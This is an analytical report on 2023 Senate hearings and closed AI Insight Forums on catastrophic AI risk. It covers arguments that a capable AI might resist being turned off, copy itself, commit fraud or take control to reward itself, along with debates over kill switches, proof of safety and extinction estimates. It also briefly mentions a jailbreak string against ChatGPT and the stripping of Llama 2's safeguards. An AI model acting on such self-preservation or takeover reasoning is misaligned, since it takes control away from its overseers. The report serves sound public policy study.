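Bengio's argument that humans could lose control of AI starts with a system that has a goal and can plan. The system will not reach its goal if someone turns it off, so if it is capable enough, it may conclude that it has to stay on. If a person then tries to turn it off, "a conflict may ensue". A developer could build in this drive to survive on purpose, but it could also arise unintentionally from an ordinary goal. Bengio acknowledged that this might seem like science fiction but insisted that it was sound computer science.

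Bengio compared the difficulty of setting goals for an AI system to that of writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so a contractor can follow its wording and still exploit the gaps. Lawmakers usually close a loophole after somebody has used it. Bengio thought this would be too late with a sufficiently powerful AI system, since it might do irreparable harm the first time it exploited one.

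To explain how a computer program could hurt anyone, Bengio imagined a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account. He did not think anyone could guarantee that it would be unable to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, pay people to carry out tasks, or design a biological weapon. This argument puts the burden on developers to show that such a machine is safe before they build it, but it does not show that the machine is coming or that it would behave in this way. Bengio conceded that the most extreme risks were very uncertain and said he leaned towards prudence because the potential damage was so large.

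### Russell on requiring proof of safety

In the summary of his written testimony, Russell wrote that researchers did not understand how to control AGI, so achieving it in that state of ignorance would present catastrophic risks "up to and including human extinction". He wanted the law to treat AI as it treats aircraft and medicines, where the company selling a product must show that it meets set safety criteria. If the company cannot do this, "so be it". He added that food safety experts had assured him there were far more rules for sandwiches than for AI.

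Russell acknowledged that his proposal was incomplete because nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human survival. In the meantime, he proposed minimum rules for all systems. Under these rules, no system could copy itself, break into other computers, defame real people or help terrorists build biological weapons. If a system did any of these things, the company would have to withdraw it from the market until the company could prove that it would never do so again. Russell thought this threat would push companies to find out how their systems work. He also said that a system could satisfy all the rules and still be dangerous.

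A recall also happens only after a system has caused harm. It would work for a chatbot that defames people, but a system that has already copied itself to computers around the world is much harder to withdraw. Russell therefore wanted developers to install a kill switch that would also stop any copies. Bengio had described the difficulty with this, which is that the switch would have to work on a system that might have reason to disable it.

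Russell suggested changing computers to stop people who ignore the law. Computers now run any program unless something marks it as malicious. He wanted them to run a program only if it came with a proof that it was safe. Governments might be able to impose this on chip manufacturers because few factories can make advanced chips, though he called the change "a huge lift".

### Blumenthal's response

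Blumenthal had read all three written statements before he opened the hearing, and he spoke differently than he had in May. His May opening had included a recording of his cloned voice, which, in Hendrix's transcription, talked about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and inequality. When he raised the possibility of banning some AI systems that day, his example was "commercial invasions of privacy for profit", according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). He had also taken Altman's sentence about the end of humanity to be about jobs.

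In July, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary". The image of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", which might create a pandemic virus, held their attention. He told the witnesses that their testimony, which he called objective and fact-based, reinforced these fears, and he named human extinction as one of the dangers they had described. His own examples were a device that is "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off" and an AI that starts a nuclear response to an attack that has not happened.

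The first example is close to Bengio's, but the word "programmed" leaves out part of his argument, which was that the resistance might arise without anyone programming it. Blumenthal also said the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs", and he still called job loss potentially one of the worst nightmares.

Blumenthal had also changed his emphasis on regulation. In May, he had focused on how an AI agency might fail. Now he had "come to the conclusion" that the country needed one, and he wanted it to fund research into countermeasures against systems that escape control, as well as write and enforce rules. The research was Bengio's proposal, and Blumenthal adopted it before Bengio spoke at the hearing.

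The written statements probably explain much of the difference. Blumenthal had to guess what Altman feared, while Bengio and Russell set out the argument over several pages. But Blumenthal chaired the July hearing, so he may already have wanted to hear more about the subject.

After the opening statements, he spent his first round of questions on elections. In his second, he returned to loss of control and imagined a superhuman AI that might decide on its own to develop a pandemic virus, choose who should not be president, or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether humans could develop countermeasures and whether a new agency should do so.

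All three witnesses supported the research but had different priorities. Amodei said that measuring the danger came first, because any regulation would otherwise be "a rubber stamp", and he worried about doing this in time. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but he did not show the calculation. He said countermeasures would have to deal with the remaining risk, particularly from people who ignore the rules. Russell preferred methods that offer mathematical guarantees. He said that nuclear reactor designers once had to show no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years and now had to show no more than one in ten million years. AI researchers, he said, were only beginning to understand their systems well enough to do anything similar.

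Bengio wanted several secure laboratories to do the work, run by non-profit organisations and spread across allied countries. One reason he gave was that a democracy that controlled a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy, and other countries would then need their own defences. When Blumenthal asked how the laboratories would fit together, Bengio suggested starting with the G7 countries or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

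In a later round, Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", Microsoft's term for a way to shut an AI system down. He said an AI model spreading like a virus seemed "a bit like science fiction", but he thought brakes might be very important. Amodei agreed. He expected testers to wrongly pass a system as safe at least once, so companies would need a way to recall it. Blumenthal had opened the hearing by describing a device that resists being turned off, but he did not ask whether the brakes would work on such a device.

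Blumenthal then asked about Auto-GPT, which had also come up at Altman's hearing. Amodei said that such systems were not particularly effective yet but were a preview of what worried him. Blumenthal also suggested that AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents, as airlines do, and all three witnesses agreed. He dismissed a pause in development in one sentence, saying he did not think it was going to happen. He compared the industry to a gold rush without enough lawmen.

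### Hawley and the large companies

In his opening remarks, Hawley listed workers, children, consumers and national security as his priorities for legislation. He then described what he called "the true nightmare", in which one, two or three corporations control AI and become "governments unto themselves", alongside the US government and foreign powers.

Blumenthal had just spoken about human extinction and machines that resist their operators, but Hawley recast the question of control as one of ownership. His first question to Amodei was about who controlled the technology, and it led to a discussion of Google's investment in Anthropic. The witnesses had used "control" to mean whether anyone could stop an advanced AI.

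The witnesses' own statements partly supported Hawley's concern. Bengio warned against concentrating power in "a few unelected individuals" and profit-driven companies, and wanted licensing rules that would prevent this. Strict licensing could strengthen the companies that can afford to comply. But breaking up those companies would not by itself make an AI system easier to turn off, and Hawley did not ask the witnesses whether any owner, large or small, could keep control.

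In his second round of questions, Hawley took up Amodei's advice to secure the supply chain. Amodei's purpose was to keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states, but Hawley asked whether the United States should restrict importing components made in China. Amodei replied that he would rather think about where American products end up. Hawley then turned to what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to the supply of chips.

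Amodei repeated his warning, saying that new chip factories in the United States might take five to seven years, but some "very scary applications" of AI were two to three years away and truly autonomous AI perhaps not much further. Hawley answered "Yes. Good" and turned to a *Wall Street Journal* article about contractors in Kenya who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT for an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour. He called this labor exploitation and returned to the profits of the few companies that would benefit.

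Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately, which let them return to their main warnings. Amodei said Congress should have restraints on biological misuse in place by 2025 or 2026, or "we're going to have a really bad time". He saw some chance that the danger would come in 2024. Hawley called the answers helpful and asked whether AI companies should pay people for their personal data.

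*Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, quoted Hawley on the corporations and on the Senate's failure to act. It also quoted Amodei's biological forecast.

### Klobuchar and Blackburn

Klobuchar said at the start that she was particularly interested in elections, which she admitted was "not as much our focus today". She asked about labels on fake political videos, callers who imitate a granddaughter's voice to steal money, and a federal law to protect people's names, images and voices. She also wanted researchers to have access to data from social media companies. She came closest to the witnesses' larger warnings when Russell told her about his three years of fruitless negotiations with one platform, and she remarked that they did not seem to have three years to spare on AI.

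Blackburn compared AI to social media, which had put children in touch with drug dealers even though nobody designed it to. She asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he answered, "No." She spent the rest of her round on privacy and musicians. She said the country singer Martina McBride had tried to build a playlist on Spotify and had to refresh the suggestions thirteen times before a song by a woman appeared.

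Klobuchar and Blackburn both asked about subjects on which they already had bills or committee work under way. Klobuchar was working on election legislation as chair of the Rules Committee, and Blackburn hoped her Kids Online Safety Act, written with Blumenthal, would leave committee that week. The table sorts the responses to the two main warnings. None of the senators disputed or mocked either warning.

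| Senator | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Taken up | Taken up | Elections, superhuman AI, countermeasures, safety brakes, openly released models |
| Hawley (R) | Set aside | Recast as corporate power | Google, chips and China, labor, personal data |
| Klobuchar (D) | Set aside | Set aside | Elections, scams, access to data |
| Blackburn (R) | Set aside | Set aside | Children, privacy, musicians |

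### Comparing misuse with loss of control

The biological warning looks easier to legislate on than the warning about loss of control. Its mechanism is simple, since few people know how to make a biological weapon and many more might learn from AI. Witnesses were also given a date for the threat, and the attacker would be a terrorist or a hostile state, which governments already have agencies to pursue. Loss of control requires legislators to imagine serious harm that no one intends, and Bengio could only place it between a few years and a couple of decades away.

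News coverage focused on the biological warning. Fox News led with biological attacks, and the Washington Times (2023) began with bioweapons and mentioned existential risk in the second paragraph. It reported Amodei as saying that humanity faces such a risk in the long term. His wording in the transcript was less firm, as he spoke of whether autonomous models "might threaten humanity".

The senators did not show the same preference in their questions. Three of the four who spoke asked about neither danger as the witnesses had described it. Blumenthal asked about both but pressed harder on loss of control, with questions on countermeasures, safety brakes and Auto-GPT that all dealt with systems that might act against their operators. His most specific question about biology was whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test AI models, since Anthropic had used leading experts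 while another company had reportedly used graduate students.

Blumenthal was willing to consider a threat with no human culprit. He took the biological warning and removed the human attacker, so that the AI developed the virus on its own. He also reused the warning's date, telling the hearing that "a number of you" had put the worst biological dangers two years away, although only Amodei had given that forecast. Existing agencies made little difference either. Amodei proposed NIST for tests of every kind, including tests of whether a system could escape control, but Blumenthal wanted a new body for all of it. One senator's questions are weak evidence about Congress as a whole, and biological risk did appear in later bills.

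Blumenthal asked about the misuse of models that anyone can download. His first example was a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that people had built to make sexual images without consent. Bengio repeated a question from Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, about whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if the bombs were software. Russell compared releasing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a warning label. Amodei thought the models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but a company can cut off a user who misuses a model on its own servers, and it loses that power once it releases the model.

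### Doubts about the dates

The panel included no sceptic, so doubts about the witnesses' timelines came mostly from the witnesses themselves. Russell thought that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He said researchers still had to find ways for AI to form a consistent picture of the world, build up knowledge as science does, and plan over long periods, and he found it very difficult to predict when they would succeed. He also said that language models still could not add long numbers reliably, and cited researchers who had dismissed the models as "stochastic parrots".

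Russell answered these doubts with a story about Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day. On September 11, 1933, Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning, Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Blumenthal repeated Rutherford's remark at the start of his questions. The story is a good reason not to call AGI impossible, but it is little evidence of when AGI will arrive, since plenty of predicted breakthroughs have come late or not at all.

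Bengio said the three researchers who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning disagreed about whether the field already had the necessary ingredients for human-level AI. Hinton thought it probably did. Bengio and Yann LeCun thought parts of reasoning were still missing, though Bengio suspected a breakthrough might be close.

Blumenthal had some basis for saying that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, because Bengio had written of "a significant probability" that it was just a few years away. In separate comments to the National AI Advisory Committee, Bengio estimated that threats from misuse were one to three years away and that loss of control was maybe as little as five years away, "with great uncertainty".

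### The biological forecast after 2023

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested part of the forecast. The researchers gave novices laboratory tasks that model steps in producing a virus. One group could use language models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, and the group with AI did not do significantly better.

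This counts against the strongest reading of Amodei's forecast, that AI would supply everything an untrained person lacked. He had described the obstacle mainly as missing knowledge, but laboratory work also depends on practical skill. However, the trial used models from the very beginning of the period his forecast covered, and its participants were beginners. It did not test whether AI could help a trained biologist, who might need only the few pieces of specialist knowledge Amodei had in mind.

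Amodei's prediction is also hard to judge conclusively because its written version included a condition about safeguards. If nobody carries out an AI-assisted biological attack, the models may have been less useful than he expected, or the safeguards he asked for may have worked. Judging by the trial, his dates were too early for novices.

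## The closed AI Insight Forums of autumn 2023

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer of New York announced the AI Insight Forums in June 2023, between the two Judiciary hearings. His list of topics already included "guarding against doomsday scenarios," according to Nextgov's *Schumer says 'don't count Congress out' when it comes to regulating AI* (2023). He hosted the forums with Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. They held the first on September 13 and the ninth on December 6.

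Schumer thought that ordinary hearings, built around senators' questions, would not suit a subject as complex as AI. At an IBM event in July, he said that experts would sit at a table and talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", VentureBeat reported. The hosts invited all senators and staff but admitted no cameras or reporters and published no transcript. At the first forum, senators other than the hosts could ask questions only in writing, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. The four hosts later described themselves as moderators.

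The public record of the eighth forum, on doomsday scenarios, consists of Schumer's opening and closing statements, what people told reporters, and written statements from fifteen of the seventeen participants. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists none from Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, or Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese science at Georgetown University. Participants wrote their statements, of up to five pages each, before the forum, so these may differ from what they said there. Miller (2023) interviewed several participants for the website Tech Policy Press and gives the fullest independent account in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*.

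Unlike the hearings, the forums have no public transcript, so people who were not in the room cannot tell who answered whom, which warnings the senators followed up, or when a senator changed the subject.

### Objections to the closed doors

Hawley stayed away from the first forum and spoke to reporters outside it, Communications Daily (2023) reported. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reported that he called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and wanted a public hearing instead. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended. She complained to reporters that the press could not come in and that senators had "to sit there and ask no questions", according to Michigan Public (2023). She also argued that the format kept senators from holding the companies to account, according to the Washington Examiner's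 *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*.

Schumer replied that AI was so technical that senators needed to hear from experts first. He compared the forums to the work behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research. Young later said at an investors' conference, in a conversation published by a16z, that two or three hours of hearings are often too short for members to get deeply into a subject, and that people had spoken candidly at the forums without cameras. The organisers also planned for committees to hold ordinary hearings on any bills that followed.

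Young's point about depth is doubtful for the eighth forum, where seventeen participants shared two hours, or about seven minutes each if no senator spoke. Warren was right that a closed forum makes it harder to hold a company head to an answer, but senators had done little to hold Altman to one on extinction when they questioned him publicly in May.

### The first forum

Twenty-two guests came on September 13, including Altman, Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, who had founded the AI company xAI that summer. More than 65 of the 100 senators attended. Musk said there was "some chance—above zero—that AI will kill us all", according to a CNN report that Confino quotes. He appears to have said this to the press, and no published source records what he told the senators.

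In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer twice mentioned doomsday scenarios that people had raised in the closed session, each time at the end of a list that began with bias and jobs. He wanted government guardrails for every concern listed. He also reported that every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, though a guest worried only about deepfakes could have done so too.

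Other senators' reported reactions were about the event itself. Miller reported that Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming had expected "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Miller's list of the subjects discussed includes elections, jobs, privacy, national security and high-risk applications, but not extinction.

### The doomsday forum and its opening question

Far fewer senators attended on the morning of December 6. Only Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California joined the hosts for any part of the eighth forum, although staff and guests filled the room more than usual. Five senators besides the hosts came to the forum on national security that afternoon.

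The hosts invited Bengio and Russell, whom Blumenthal had also invited in July, and several people who thought the fear of extinction was baseless. Anthropic sent its co-founder Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI sent Aleksander Mądry, its head of preparedness. Other guests worked on robots, voice fraud, civil rights and biosecurity.

Schumer began by asking all seventeen for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will be disastrous for humanity, and for their "p(hope)". Miller reported that they had thirty seconds each. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) confirmed the p(doom) question with people who were in the room. Schumer told Axios that the topic came up but would not give his own number. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal".

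The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, put his figure in the double digits. He told Miller that he did not care much whether the odds were those of a coin flip (50 per cent), two heads in a row (25 per cent) or Russian roulette (about 17 per cent), since all were "unacceptably high". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gave no number but put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

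Russell rejected the question. He said that doom was "a decision problem" and that, unlike the weather, the outcome depended on what people decided. He also told Miller that some participants had answered zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. This account comes from a single participant who disagreed with them. Nobody has published the names of those who said zero, or what Kaplan and Mądry answered.

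### Why Bourgon, Bengio and Russell expected a loss of control

Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, made the boldest claim of the three, that AI would not stop at the human level. He used the example of chess, where machines soon passed the best humans and stayed ahead once programmers had automated the game. He expected the same to happen with scientific research, persuasion and planning how to gain power.

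Bourgon then compared people with the species they have wiped out. People did not hate those animals, he argued, but were cleverer and had goals that conflicted with the animals' interests. To keep people from the same fate, developers would have to give a smarter machine goals that suit people, which researchers call alignment. Bourgon thought this would require a deep understanding of the machine, which developers do not have. They design a learning method, which produces trillions of numbers that somehow generate the behaviour. He concluded that if developers built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, "the most likely outcome" would be human extinction.

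His argument about understanding shows that developers cannot guarantee a machine's goals. To conclude that extinction is the most likely result, he also needs the premise that most of the goals a machine might acquire are incompatible with human survival. The example of the extinct species illustrates this premise but does not prove it. Altman had argued for a similar premise in his 2015 blog post.

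Bourgon did not think the AI systems of 2023 threatened humanity, and he hoped alignment was solvable, perhaps over several generations. He wanted nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. He proposed to enforce this through computing hardware, which is expensive and hard to obtain. Congress could begin with a registry showing where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. It could also empower the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce to stop development of any system that posed an unacceptable danger.

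In July, Bengio had explained why a capable system with almost any goal might resist being turned off. His December statement, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), described how such a system might come to have a harmful goal. A person could simply order it to preserve itself above everything else. Some AI researchers had said publicly that they would like to see machines replace humanity, and Bengio wanted deliberate attempts to bring this about to be a crime.

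A well-meaning developer could fail too. Nobody knows how to build limits into a model reliably, and researchers had found a string of characters that made ChatGPT answer any request, including one for instructions to build weapons. Developers train models by rewarding good behaviour but cannot check which goals the models learn. Bengio cited theoretical results indicating that a capable system might come to pursue the reward itself and take control from its operators to reward itself. He also described how people could lose control without any conflict, as organisations hand over one decision after another to AI because it is cheaper and faster and their competitors are doing the same.

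Bengio admitted that nobody could be fully sure of dangers that had not been reproduced in a laboratory, but he still called catastrophe "a distinct possibility, not a remote one". He argued that a developer could not be relied on to unplug a dangerous system, because the developer might be unscrupulous or gaining too much from it, so he wanted a regulator to hold a one-way off-switch. This would help against a reluctant company, but much less against a system that had already copied itself around the world.

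In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) repeated much of his July testimony and answered two common misunderstandings. He said the danger lay in machines' competence, just as a chess player loses because the opponent is better. People who had seen films like *Terminator* thought the danger was that machines might become conscious. He also said a machine would not need a body to do harm, a point Bengio had made in July. As an example of unintended harm, he said that chatbots talking to hundreds of millions of people every day might gradually make them more hostile to China and a nuclear war more likely.

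Bengio and Russell both wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe, Bengio before full training and Russell before release. A test at release would come too late if a model became dangerous during training, and Altman had said in May that this could happen. Russell also wanted every copy of an openly released model to carry the kill switch he had proposed in July. He did not explain what would stop users from deleting it, although he wrote in the same statement that removing other safeguards from open models was trivially easy.

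### Ng's electric motor

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs the investment firm AI Fund, accepted that AI needed regulation. In *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he distinguished a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as blenders and electric cars. He argued that regulators can list what might go wrong with a car, but a motor has too many uses to regulate sensibly on its own. A motor's power is also a poor guide to its danger, because a small motor can run the equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Ng thought the amount of computation used to train a model, which Altman and Bengio wanted to use as a threshold, was a poor guide for the same reason. He preferred rules that became stricter with the risk of the application and the number of people it reached.

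This was a stronger form of IBM's argument from May, because Ng explained why size was the wrong measure and offered another. But Bourgon and Bengio were worried about systems that, unlike a motor, plan and act on their own. Such a system might do harm before anybody had turned it into a product.

On extinction, Ng wrote, "I just don't get it". He thought that most arguments for it came down to "it could happen", which nobody can disprove. He suggested breaking a feared catastrophe into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. For extinction within a century, he put the chance that a leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1 per cent. He gave less than 1 per cent to the other leading systems failing to notice and stop it, and less than 1 per cent to it gaining the means to kill everyone:

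0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or one in ten million.

At that rate, he calculated, AI would be expected to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

Ng called the estimate hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable. It does let critics see which step to dispute. The result depends heavily on the inputs, and assigning each step a probability of 10 per cent gives one in a thousand. The steps may be connected, because if companies train their leading systems in similar ways, a flaw in one may exist in the others, and those systems would then be less likely to stop the first. The calculation also covers only one route to extinction.

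Ng based the first step partly on how well current models behave. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (2023), published a week after the forum, he described giving GPT-4 a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, then asking it to reduce carbon emissions and pointing out that humans were the main cause. Over many attempts, GPT-4 never used the command and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign. Bourgon also thought current systems posed no such threat, but he and Ng disagreed about whether much can be inferred from these models' good behaviour about machines far more capable than people.

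Ng took biological weapons more seriously. He compared asking AI for help with a weapon to asking ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal: the advice is sensible, but the hard work remains. If AI speeds up a part of the job that takes 10 per cent of the effort, he wrote, at least 90 per cent of the effort remains. This is a good answer if the main obstacle is labour. But if attackers lack one piece of secret knowledge, as Amodei had suggested in July, supplying it could matter far more than its share of the effort. Ng acknowledged this and suggested that developers keep such knowledge out of training data.

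### Omaar on "God-like AI" and Casado on evidence

In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar objected to religious language in the debate, such as "God-like AI", a phrase the investor Ian Hogarth had popularised in the *Financial Times* that April. She argued that such language makes scientists sound arrogant and disaster sound certain, without adding any facts. Her main comparison was with the Large Hadron Collider, the European particle accelerator, which newspapers called a "God machine". Some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought it would have been wrong to stop the research.

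The comparison shows that experts and journalists can frighten the public with a remote possibility, but it is less useful for estimating the risk from AI. Physicists could use a well-tested theory to work out what the collider might do, whereas Omaar herself described AI safety research as being at an early stage.

She argued that policymakers needed a better understanding of the threats because they could not know which experts were right. She proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, and plan how to respond and whom to alert if somebody built it. The plan does not assume that AGI is coming soon. Its weakness, from Bourgon's point of view, is that a dangerous system might already exist by the time the institute raised the alarm.

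Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the most hostile to the warnings. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he wrote that people who predicted the end of humanity offered "minimal or no data", and that acting on their fears could distract from real problems such as cyberattacks. He also thought licensing would favour large companies and help China overtake the United States.

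Casado's statement mostly defended open-source AI. When anyone can inspect a piece of software, more people look for its flaws and they fix them sooner. University researchers who cannot afford to build large models also depend on free ones. But while programmers can read ordinary source code, even a model's makers cannot read the trillions of numbers inside it. Casado claimed that recent advances had "solved this problem". He cited no research, and Bourgon and Russell both wrote the opposite in their statements for the same forum. Bengio noted another drawback of open models, that somebody had stripped the safety protections from Meta's freely available Llama 2 for only a few hundred dollars.

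Casado and Bengio differed most over the burden of proof. Bengio wanted regulators to treat a powerful system as unsafe until its developer showed otherwise, while Casado wanted people who predicted catastrophe to produce evidence before Congress restricted anything. Neither side had direct evidence about machines that did not yet exist, so the choice of who had to provide proof largely decided the policy.

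### What the organisers said afterwards

Participants disagreed about whether AGI should be the main worry, according to Okezue Bell, president of the nonprofit Fidutam. He told Miller that several people thought solving nearer problems, such as discrimination and disinformation, would help prevent the larger ones. Some participants discussed whether companies were exaggerating the danger to gain from regulation, but attendees said the room quickly rejected that theory. Russell thought people were entitled to doubt the risk only if they knew how to control such systems, and nobody had claimed to know.

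Schumer told reporters that the panelists had taken a calmer approach than the public warnings might suggest, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. He also told Axios that some participants were less alarmed about catastrophic risks than he had expected, but he did not name them. A calm tone can also accompany a high estimate of the danger. Bourgon, for example, wrote soberly that extinction was the most likely outcome of building such machines too soon.

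Young told the Washington Examiner that there were "many gradations" between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level" risks, and that Congress needed a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. Such a scale is sensible for misuse, where an attack might kill ten people or ten million. It fits less well with Bourgon's view that losing control of smarter machines would probably kill everyone. Young's scale could include that outcome, but he did not say where he would put it.

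Young was more specific in the conversation that a16z published after the forums. Casado, whose firm was hosting the event, interviewed him. Young said there were many "fantastical doomsday scenarios", but perhaps a couple were real and the country had to hedge against them. Casado recalled that Young had asked for his p(doom) at the forum, and asked Young for his. Young answered "low, but not non-existent". He wanted people to study the danger much more before the government took costlier action. He also said the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have pushed ahead aggressively with regulation.

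Rounds told Axios that the group was looking at "five or six" bills but would not name any. He expected strict European rules to drive AI companies to the United States, and did not want American rules to drive them to the country's adversaries. His published comments do not mention extinction. Heinrich co-led the hour on solutions with Rounds, but reporters recorded only that he and the other hosts had learned a lot and thought it important to act.

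Schumer and Young therefore took up the claim. Schumer gave it a forum and asked every guest about it, and Young accepted that a small chance of disaster justified precautions. Rounds set it aside, at least when he spoke to the press. Too little of what Heinrich said is public to tell how he responded to it.

### Schumer's opening and closing statements

In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked the participants to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" and to avoid the usual comparisons with fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons, which he found clumsy. Two hours later, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he listed four points he thought everyone could agree on. The table shows the two texts side by side.

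| Subject | Opening | Closing |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "The ultimate dual-use technology", less dangerous in most uses than nuclear power | The same phrase, with "immediate and long-term risks" if people leave AI unchecked |
| The call for a six-month pause | Mentioned as a sign of experts' fears | Not mentioned |
| New pathogens | Could AI make them easier to create? | Not mentioned |
| Superintelligence | AI so capable that people would see it as a "digital god" | Not mentioned, though "existential risk" remains |
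| Timing | How many breakthroughs away is it? | Not mentioned |
| AI systems that interact with little supervision | A danger that people do not understand | Not mentioned |
| Open-source models | Pros and cons | Could be a powerful aid to safety, if leading developers become more open |
| Guardrails | Which ones, "if any"? | Congress "must create and enforce" them, for bias and disinformation as well as long-term risks |
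| Other countries | Would they slow down too? | Not mentioned |
| Alignment research | Not mentioned | "Key to decreasing existential risk", with a role for the federal government |

Schumer became firmer about the need to act but less specific about the danger. He dropped "if any" from his remark about guardrails and now accepted that AI posed an existential risk which research could reduce. But he no longer mentioned the pathogen or the superhuman machine, and he did not use the words "extinction" or "loss of control" in either statement. He also left out the measures that would have cost companies most, including Bengio's proof of safety before training and Bourgon's limits on chips.

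One reason is that Schumer always tried to highlight areas of consensus in his closing statements, as he said at the ninth forum that afternoon (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*). He would naturally leave out a claim that had split the guests, such as the likelihood of extinction.

Casado had argued that open models were safer, but Bengio and Russell had both written that releasing powerful models freely would increase the danger. Schumer presented Casado's side of this dispute as common ground, although he attached a condition about how the leading developers behave. Weber (2023) reported in *Schumer stresses role of open-source AI development to avoid ‘doomsday’ scenarios* that he stressed the same point and said open source had been a big part of every forum.

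Public funding for research had wider support. Bengio wanted it for alignment, and Bourgon wanted it for tests of dangerous capabilities. Ng asked Congress to fund NIST and the Department of Energy to calculate the odds of each catastrophe, partly because he expected most of the fears to prove unfounded. In the U.S. Senate AI roadmap of May 2024, the four organisers listed the eighth forum as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

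## Reasons members and witnesses gave for dismissing the risk

On September 12, 2023, the day before Schumer's first closed forum, Blumenthal's subcommittee held its third public hearing on AI. The witnesses were William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. Seven senators attended. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted comments on the legislative framework they had just published, which would require licenses for companies that develop high-risk AI.

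In his opening remarks, Blumenthal recalled asking Altman in May what his greatest fear was. He repeated his own answer, mass unemployment, but not Altman's, and did not mention the extinction warnings he had described at length in July.

### Dally's "science fiction"

Dally himself brought up the fear some people had that the most advanced AI models would become AGI that escaped human control and caused harm. He told the senators that "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence is science fiction, not reality", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He argued that AI is a computer program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, so people would always decide how much power to give it.

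Smith, who spoke next, also used the phrase "science fiction", but he wanted to make sure that the threats people worry about "remain part of science fiction and don't become a new reality". He therefore proposed safety brakes, like the circuit breaker in a house, for any AI that runs an electrical grid, a water supply or a fleet of self-driving cars. Unlike Dally, who thought the nature of software ruled out the danger, Smith thought engineers and lawmakers had to prevent it.

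Blumenthal replied to Dally that "science fiction has a way of coming true". He said that many people shared the fear and that it affected their trust in AI "whether it's fact-based or not". In July, he had called the testimony behind these fears objective and fact-based. By September he no longer vouched for it, and he asked Dally both how to counter the public's perception and how to stop the fiction from becoming real.

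When Blumenthal misquoted Dally as saying that autonomous AI was fiction, Dally corrected him, noting that self-driving cars already exist. He then argued that people could keep control of AI, because a model takes an input and produces an output, and the output can do no harm unless somebody connects it to something harmful. For any critical use, he wanted a person placed between the output and the system it would affect. He said that as long as people were careful about this, AI would not shut down the power grid or make airplanes fall out of the sky.

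This answer is weaker than Dally's opening statement, in which he said that people will always decide how much power to give AI. Here he said only that they could keep control if they were careful. That depends on how companies and customers behave, and some had already stopped being careful in this sense. Auto-GPT, which Marcus had raised in May, let language models act online without a person approving each step.

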